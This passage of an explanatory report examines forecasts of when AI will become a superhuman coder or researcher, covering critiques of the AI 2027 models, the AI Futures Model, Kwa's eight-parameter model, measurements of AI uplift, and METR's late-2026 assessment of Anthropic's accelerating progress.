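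The forecasters replied that the doubling time depends on an AI's level of ability. They would expect an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon to double its horizon much more slowly than one with a 15-minute horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time. This makes the curve coherent, but it also means the forecast depends on having the right doubling time for AI at exactly the 15-minute level, although the 4.5-month estimate came from models with a wide range of horizons.

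titotal also criticized the use of a fixed 10% with no uncertainty. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the choice had been crude and had simply seemed "roughly reasonable".

Other curves fit the past equally well. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they were nearly indistinguishable over the years METR had measured. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The AI 2027 forecasters agreed with this part of the critique. They rely mainly on conceptual arguments and regard the recent speed-up in METR's data as weak evidence for acceleration.

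The forecasters withdrew an argument, made in a footnote, that AI companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them and that this made superexponential growth more likely. Shrinking delays make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies, so the underlying trend would be slower than it appeared.

The largest error titotal found was in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up research. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which produced factors below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had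 been slowing research down.

A hand calculation shows how much the error in the published formula mattered. It assumes, as the authors did, that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. With Lifland's median threshold and the adjustments for cost and unreleased models, the wait without help from AI is 76 months on the steady trend and 40 on the accelerating one. The published formula shortens these waits to about 40 and 21 months, while the intended formula shortens them to 49 and 26. In the authors' simulations, correcting the formula delayed the median by nine months.

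Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The biggest change added 13 months to the median by allowing for diminishing returns, since each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last. Letting acceleration begin at a longer horizon instead of at the start added five months, and making the 10% figure uncertain added one.

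| Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizons, May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmark and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

Applying all of both critics' corrections moved the time-horizon median more than two years later, to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrections added no new information about the threshold or about AI.

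The critique also objected to the graph that most readers saw, in which a curve rises through METR's data to a superhuman coder in 2027. The forecasters had drawn a simplified curve instead of plotting the model's output. Each doubling in it was supposed to be 15% easier, but they later found a bug in that too. They apologized and added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

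titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it. The authors answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who spends years at law school, for example, is assuming that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. They are right that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the assumption. But a reader who faces such a decision would learn more from separate forecasts for steady and accelerating growth than from a single median, which mostly reflects how much weight the forecaster gives to each.

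### The second method: a benchmark and the gaps after it

Lifland gave more weight to the other model because it lists the differences between test tasks and real work instead of raising the threshold to allow for all of them. It first estimates when AI will *saturate* RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built, meaning score close to the best that people can achieve. It then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder.

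Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks and set saturation at a score of 1.5, which they thought the best human expert would average with eight hours per task. The median person scored 0.66 in that time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. An S-curve fitted to past scores predicted saturation in 2026.

The forecasters defined a series of milestones that come after saturation, each keeping the demands of the one before and adding another. They estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress, as did two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

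| What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large code bases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
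| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

*Median estimates, in months at the 2024 pace.*

Adding medians understates the likely total, because the estimates are skewed towards long delays. Lifland's 80% interval for working without tests was 0.8 to 45 months. His lognormal distribution has a median of 6 months but an average of about 21. The simulation also assumed that the gaps are correlated, so if one takes longer than expected, the others probably will too. This widens the forecast, since long and short gaps are less likely to cancel out.

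The first gap still concerns time horizons, but the threshold is much lower and less uncertain. Both forecasters put the required horizon between 8 and 1,000 hours, a span of 7 doublings instead of Lifland's earlier 13.8. They expected AI to have a horizon of two or three hours when it saturated RE-Bench, which leaves about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months on a steady trend and 12 on an accelerating one, so the choice of curve matters much less here than in the simpler model.

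The uncertainty is then in the other gaps, whose sizes the forecasters mostly had to guess. Jurkovic's estimate for work without tests is one of the better supported. In METR's data on tasks longer than an hour, AI's best success rate on messy tasks matched its best rate on tidier tasks about seven months earlier. On shorter tasks the lag was 15 months. FutureSearch expected a longer delay, partly because AI agents relied heavily on feedback and could struggle without it. On RE-Bench, they had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts.

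titotal argued that the benchmark contributed almost nothing. The forecasters had not fed the fitted S-curve into the simulation, but had chosen their own saturation dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The fit itself depended on a guess that scores would level off near 2.0. With a ceiling below 1.5, AI would never saturate the benchmark at all. The authors defended the use of judgment but largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, blamed it partly on lack of time, and dropped it from their next model.

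The list of gaps was more useful than the benchmark. FutureSearch's forecasters thought AI would take longer to learn to work without feedback than to complete any other step. METR's November 2026 results on open-ended tasks suggest the forecasters were right to expect a large gap there.

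## The AI Futures Model and the search for a better scale

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier models with a larger one, the AI Futures Model. The simpler of the old models derived a date almost directly from the trend in time horizons. The new model uses time horizons only to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates AI research to estimate when a company will have that much.

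As before, the forecaster first chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then converts it into effective compute using the rates at which the two have been growing. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling of the horizon requires 2.35 times as much effective compute as the one before. In spring 2026 the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so a required horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) was 10.4 doublings away, and an Automated Coder would have needed about 7,000 times the effective compute of the best AI at the time. If each doubling instead takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, the figure falls to about 300.

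In the simulation, companies add chips and staff at rates the forecaster sets. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. More coding allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and these raise effective compute again. Several things slow this loop down. Doubling the coding labor working in parallel gets only about 1.4 times as much done, experiments need computing power as well as code, and each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last.

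### Why the date moved by up to five years

With every input set to Lifland's median, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth in time horizons accelerated, and in September 2028 if it stayed steady. The new model predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates.

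| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, not just labor | 1 year |

The explanation suggests that diminishing returns account for half of the two-year delay in the first row and the interpolation bug that titotal found for a quarter, though it doesn't give exact shares. New data account for only 0.6 years of the total, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. The rest of the total comes from changes in the authors' views about how AI research works.

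A forecaster's intervals for the inputs do not cover mistakes of this kind. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. In April 2025, Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes by setting his own median at 2030, later than that of either model at the time. He did so again in December, setting his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, compared with the new model's late 2030.

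Newspapers reported the change as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that these articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so the comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which he means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. By January 2026 it was December 2030, a delay of two or three years. It had moved much further before, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020, and then to 2027 by the end of 2022.

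### A new AI lowers the threshold

By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its test and measured several new models, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

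Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. AI Futures Project says he did this because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend starting from 1.5 hours, the shorter doubling time moves the date of crossing a three-year threshold 18 months earlier, about three times the effect of lowering the threshold to one year.

Opus 4.6 therefore affected the forecast twice, as a high data point on the trend and as a reason to lower the threshold. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than expected from its time horizon, because that is evidence that a shorter horizon is enough. But if Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because the long horizon itself impressed him, he counted the same evidence twice.

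How useful an AI is at a given horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure the horizon. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave AI very large programming projects in early 2026. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that, after an hour or two of written guidance, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be 4 times as long. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, he thought the horizon was a third to half as long as on METR's.

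The same AI's horizons could thus differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. Greenblatt put the horizon on the easily checked tasks at between a month and several years, so AI may already have passed a one-year horizon on them at 50% success, yet nobody thought it was an Automated Coder. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails them, so its mistakes rarely ruin the project. Most AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgment, and Greenblatt found AI's judgment poor. A required horizon of one year is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies the kind of task.

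### Uplift as the scale

In December, Kokotajlo had already said that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if someone had measured it well every six months for a few years. He also worried that METR would stop measuring time horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost so much. No one produced those uplift measurements, but the group still made uplift its preferred scale in August 2026.

In the simple version, the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the threshold and D the doubling time of the gain, the wait is

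T = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates of 2, 20 and 5 months give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Changed to | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 |
| Uplift at the threshold | 10 | 16 |
| Uplift at the threshold | 40 | 26 |
| Today's uplift | 1.2 | 33 |
| Today's uplift | 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of the gain | 3.5 months | 15 |
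| Doubling time of the gain | 7 months | 30 |

A fourfold range for the threshold changes the date by only 10 months, whereas Lifland's range of required horizons in *AI 2027* changed it by 62 months on a steady trend. Today's uplift, which people can at least try to measure, now affects the date twice as much as the threshold does.

The figure of 20 is still a guess and does not follow directly from the definition of an Automated Coder. A company would be indifferent between its AI and its programmers when each could do the same amount of work alone. If AI were equally good at every coding task and its work simply added to that of humans, the uplift at that point would be only 2, since the two together would do twice as much as the programmers alone. The threshold is higher because AI's abilities are uneven. By the time AI can do its worst tasks without people, it will be far faster than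 people at most of the others. So a forecaster who chooses 20 is guessing how uneven AI's abilities will be. A few tasks that remain hard for AI could push the threshold well above 40.

Lifland and colleagues handle this in the full model by estimating how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. The forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast the gain is doubling. The model finds the distribution that matches both, then calculates the effective compute at which AI could do the whole range of tasks. With Kokotajlo's estimates, this gives the threshold of 32 mentioned earlier. The gain doubles faster as the threshold approaches, because the model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Lifland and colleagues expect this acceleration to matter much less than it does for time horizons.

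### Revenue, and three methods that agree

The August update added a third scale, the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The model extends this relation to the revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, and the forecaster again has to guess that revenue.

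A tenfold error in that guess moves the date by about a year if revenue keeps growing tenfold annually, and by 15 months if it grows sixfold, in the middle of the range the authors expected. Companies publish revenue figures, or journalists obtain them, so today's revenue is better known than today's uplift. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it could rise tenfold without AI becoming better at programming.

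The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", since he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. The agreement made him somewhat more confident. His fourth method used the group's estimate that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the methods could have been wrong in different ways. Suppose three estimates each have a standard deviation of σ and each pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

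σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3.

Averaging the three estimates reduces the standard deviation by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, the estimates would usually agree even if all of them were badly wrong.

The correlation here is probably high. One person chose the threshold on each scale, and he already had a view about how far away the Automated Coder was. He had lowered one of the thresholds in April because a new AI impressed him. All three methods then pass through the same simulation, with the same assumptions about chips and staff. The fourth method's yardstick is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. That guards against deliberate adjustment but not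 a shared intuition. A better test would have different people set the threshold on each scale without seeing the others' answers.

The three authors' overall forecasts in August suggest that who chooses the inputs matters more than which method they use.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
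| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

*Dates for an Automated Coder if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.*

The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other. All three thought the threshold might be very close, but they disagreed about what to expect if it was not. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were overconfident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's honesty and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit uplift. Lifland added time for errors in the model and for a possible shortage of training data.

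### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR and the lead author of its time-horizon paper, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. He spent about 15 hours building an alternative, which he published through METR in February 2026 as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

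Let C be computing power, L human research labor, S the efficiency of algorithms and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is C × S. The first equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does three-quarters of the tasks, people finish the remaining quarter four times as fast. This is why L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

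In the second equation, automation follows an S-curve as effective compute grows:

f = 1/(1 + (E₅₀/(C × S))^v),

where E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. A larger v means that each gain in effective compute automates more work.

Kwa drew the inputs at random from these ranges:

- The share of tasks automated in January 2026 was between 25% and 50%, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.
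- Algorithms were becoming 5 times as efficient per year.
- The value of 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 73% automation therefore takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.
- Labor accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined exponent α + ζ, which is itself between 0.8 and 1.
- β is between 0.3 and 1.
- Research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.
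- Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

In this model, the automated share f approaches 100% but never reaches it. The S-curve in the AI Futures Model levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute, but Kwa found the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. To produce a date, he instead used 99% automation, which the median simulation reaches in 2032. In most simulations, research output rises to between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

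The two approaches are closer than they look. Uplift in Kwa's model is 1/(1 − f), and substituting the S-curve gives

uplift − 1 = (C × S/E₅₀)^v.

So if effective compute grows exponentially, the gain does too, as in the group's simple model from August. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and the gain doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months, depending on v. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of those doubling times, and the middle of the range for 1/v gives 9.2 months.

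Under this formula, the forecast date also depends heavily on choosing 99% as the threshold. An uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's threshold for coding, corresponds to 95% automation, though the thresholds aren't strictly comparable because Kwa's uplift covers all AI research, not just coding. Starting from 37.5% in January 2026, with the gain doubling every 9.2 months, AI reaches 95% in late 2029, 99% in late 2031 and 99.9% in early 2034. With a doubling time of 5 months, it reaches 99% by early 2029. The difference between Kwa's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2027 or 2028 therefore comes from the speed of the trend as well as the threshold.

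Kwa made several assumptions that delay the predicted date. He ruled out superexponential growth in time horizons, let unautomated tasks limit everything else, and gave AI no superhuman research taste. Slow automation or steeply diminishing returns alone would not usually push 99% automation past 2036, but the two together could. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His results don't fully support that conclusion, because a model without research taste can't be used to predict when AI will match the best researchers at choosing what to study. He also could not test the model against past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

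### Does uplift narrow the range?

Kwa objected mainly to the larger model's parameter for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing only that parameter moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to settle the parameter's value, and that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower forecasts.

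Part of that 21-year range came from the larger model's very high default threshold, a horizon of about 125 years of human work, which takes a long time to reach with steady growth. The growth parameter matters less to a forecaster who thinks the threshold is closer. Kokotajlo's threshold at the time was three years, and with his settings, switching to steady growth delayed the Automated Coder by only five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months moved the date earlier, to 2030.

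Lifland welcomed models built on uplift but doubted that they would narrow the range by much. He thought Kwa's results gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. He argued that forecasters knew very little about current uplift or about whether automation follows the S-curve that Kwa had assumed.

Kwa replied that if uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, AI was automating 37.5% of the work. If it had automated at most 20% a year earlier, automation was already rising steeply. If automation continued along the same S-curve, it would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below the 125 years in the larger model. If this argument is right, forecasters could already give less weight to dates in the late 2040s.

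Lifland then pointed out that the 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the group's website, was out of date and should have been 1.8. If uplift was 1.25 in early 2025, a rise to 1.6 means that the gain above 1 doubled every 9.5 months, while a rise to 1.8 means that it doubled every 7 months. If AI had automated only 10% of the work in early 2025 instead of 20%, the rise to 1.6 would imply a doubling time of 5 months. When uplift is near 1, small differences in the estimates change the doubling time substantially, and nobody knows uplift to within a few tenths.

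Kwa and Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better scale by the end of 2026, and Lifland's group adopted it in August. Kwa was right that the threshold is much less uncertain on the uplift scale, but the date is not correspondingly certain, as Lifland expected, because today's level of uplift and the speed of its growth are now the main uncertainties. Kwa also said that his overall views were less certain than his model. Research can reduce the remaining uncertainty, but it could not do the same for a threshold that lay anywhere between one month and 1,200 years.

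### Measured and self-reported uplift

The most careful measurements come from randomized trials. METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The formula can't give a wait in that case, because there is no gain to double.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Developers had also begun to avoid the trial, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which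 probably made the avoidance worse. Trials like this become harder to run as AI improves, because the people who benefit most refuse to work without it. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), started from an overall speedup of 6% and raised it to 20% by using assumptions chosen to favor AI.

Surveys avoid that problem, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Developers in the first trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have saved a week on something hardly worth doing. METR's own employees,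 who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed very large gains. It could see the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Estimates based on records of AI use have the same weakness. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that AI cut the time seven staff members needed for the tasks they gave it by a factor of between 1.5 and 13, and treated this as a rough upper bound on their true uplift. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates are also upper bounds, since people without AI would have built less.

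AI companies are the most important setting for the Automated Coder, and their staff report some of the largest gains. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 among technical staff using Claude Mythos Preview. But the company estimated that its overall progress sped up by less than a factor of 2, because research also needs computing power. By its estimate, reaching 2 would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

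Greenblatt doubted both figures. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that Anthropic had not said what its survey asked. "Uplift" could mean how many times faster staff would have to work to make up for losing AI, or how many times more staff the company would need. The second number is larger for the same AI, because ten people rarely get as much done as one person working ten times as fast. Greenblatt's guess for the first was about 1.55. He modeled the effect on algorithms as

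(labor speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45,

and assumed that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress. A true labor speedup of 4 would then make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and a doubling would need a speedup of about 5.3, not 40. He said that if he came to believe the 4, his median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. Few measurements of present-day AI could change a forecast by that much.

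In July, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic production function gives an uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Uplift comes out near 2.8 regardless of how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast, and researchers now spend the time they saved on other things. If it is a good substitute, AI made coding only 4 or 5 times as fast, and the rest of the extra code came from researchers spending more of their time on coding.

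The uplift estimate depends more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5 and noted that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

| Estimate | Uplift | Implied wait in months |
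|---|---|---|
| METR, trial in late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22 | 44 to 32 |
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | 1.55 | 26 |
| METR, survey of value | 1.4 to 2 | 28 to 21 |
| Kwa, code output at Anthropic | 2.5 | 18 |
| METR, survey of speed | 3 | 16 |
| Anthropic, staff survey | 4 | 13 |

*Wait from the time of each estimate until uplift reaches 20, if the gain doubles every 5 months. The estimates cover different people and kinds of uplift.*

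Estimates of the doubling time from the same sources differ even more. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, so the gain above 1 doubled about every 7 months. They expected only 2.5 times by March 2027, which would mean a doubling time of 20 months. At Anthropic, code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Taking square roots of these figures, as Kwa's method does, implies a doubling time of a little over 2 months for the first increase and 8 months for the second. At those two rates, the 4.25 doublings in Kokotajlo's calculation would take 10 months or 34 months.

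## November 2026: new evidence close to the threshold

Until late 2026, estimates of uplift at AI companies came from staff surveys or from outsiders using published figures. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, drew on the company's own records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared training metrics and its forecasts for a future model. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

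Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could still publish its main conclusions, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

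METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team held this view.

The main public evidence is the AECI score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's graph, reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score rises by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data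 about equally well.

With public models alone, one can argue that AECI jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. They raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

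In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found a middle position that also matches the data quite well: a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate. On this reading, progress may have reached twice its old pace only recently, after running at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's own time horizons, which also cover many developers, accelerated even less, with their doubling time falling only from 4 months to 3.6.

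### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

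The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation in which AI assistance plays a much smaller part. Progress sped up once at each company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

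This would explain why the ratio is smaller when METR includes other developers, whose acceleration came earlier. It is also compatible with METR's view of late 2025. The disagreement is about 2026. A new training method could explain a faster pace that then stays constant, but it becomes a less convincing explanation if the pace keeps rising. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because some of METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted.

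In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up researchers but thinks computing power deserves more of the credit. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which gives a company a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the credit below 50%. Even if AI caused the extra spending, the distinction matters for forecasting because a company can copy an AI researcher more quickly than it can build another data center.

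### The AI Futures Project filters its simulations

On November 10, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. The estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August the group had judged that events were running behind the scenario.

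Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

The group's model forecasts by simulating many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the same equations and input distributions but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7x speed-up. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029.

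They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic continues its trend | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

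*For research taste, the later date allows for uncertain inputs. For uplift per index point, the later date assumes that staff reports of uplift are accurate, and the earlier one that AI automated almost nothing a year ago.*

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the research-taste method because it allows AI to speed up its own development more, and because its surviving simulations start from a higher level of research taste. In the median surviving simulation, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026.

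The taste extrapolation is more robust in one respect, because it doesn't depend on why progress sped up. If nostalgebraist is right that the new pace comes mostly from reinforcement learning, 1.7x is the wrong number for filtering the simulations. But a linear extrapolation of the recent rate of progress still reaches the threshold in 2027, if the rate holds and the forecasters have put the threshold in the right place.

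Nearly all of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in the company's figures could shift several dates at once. The labor method also depends on figures reported by staff, which may be too high, though Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than the assumed exponential.

All things considered, the group's members all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reply to the group, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

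### Why a second observation moved the date later

The group then required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November. This moved the forecast later, even though the May figure was also a sign of AI speeding up research.

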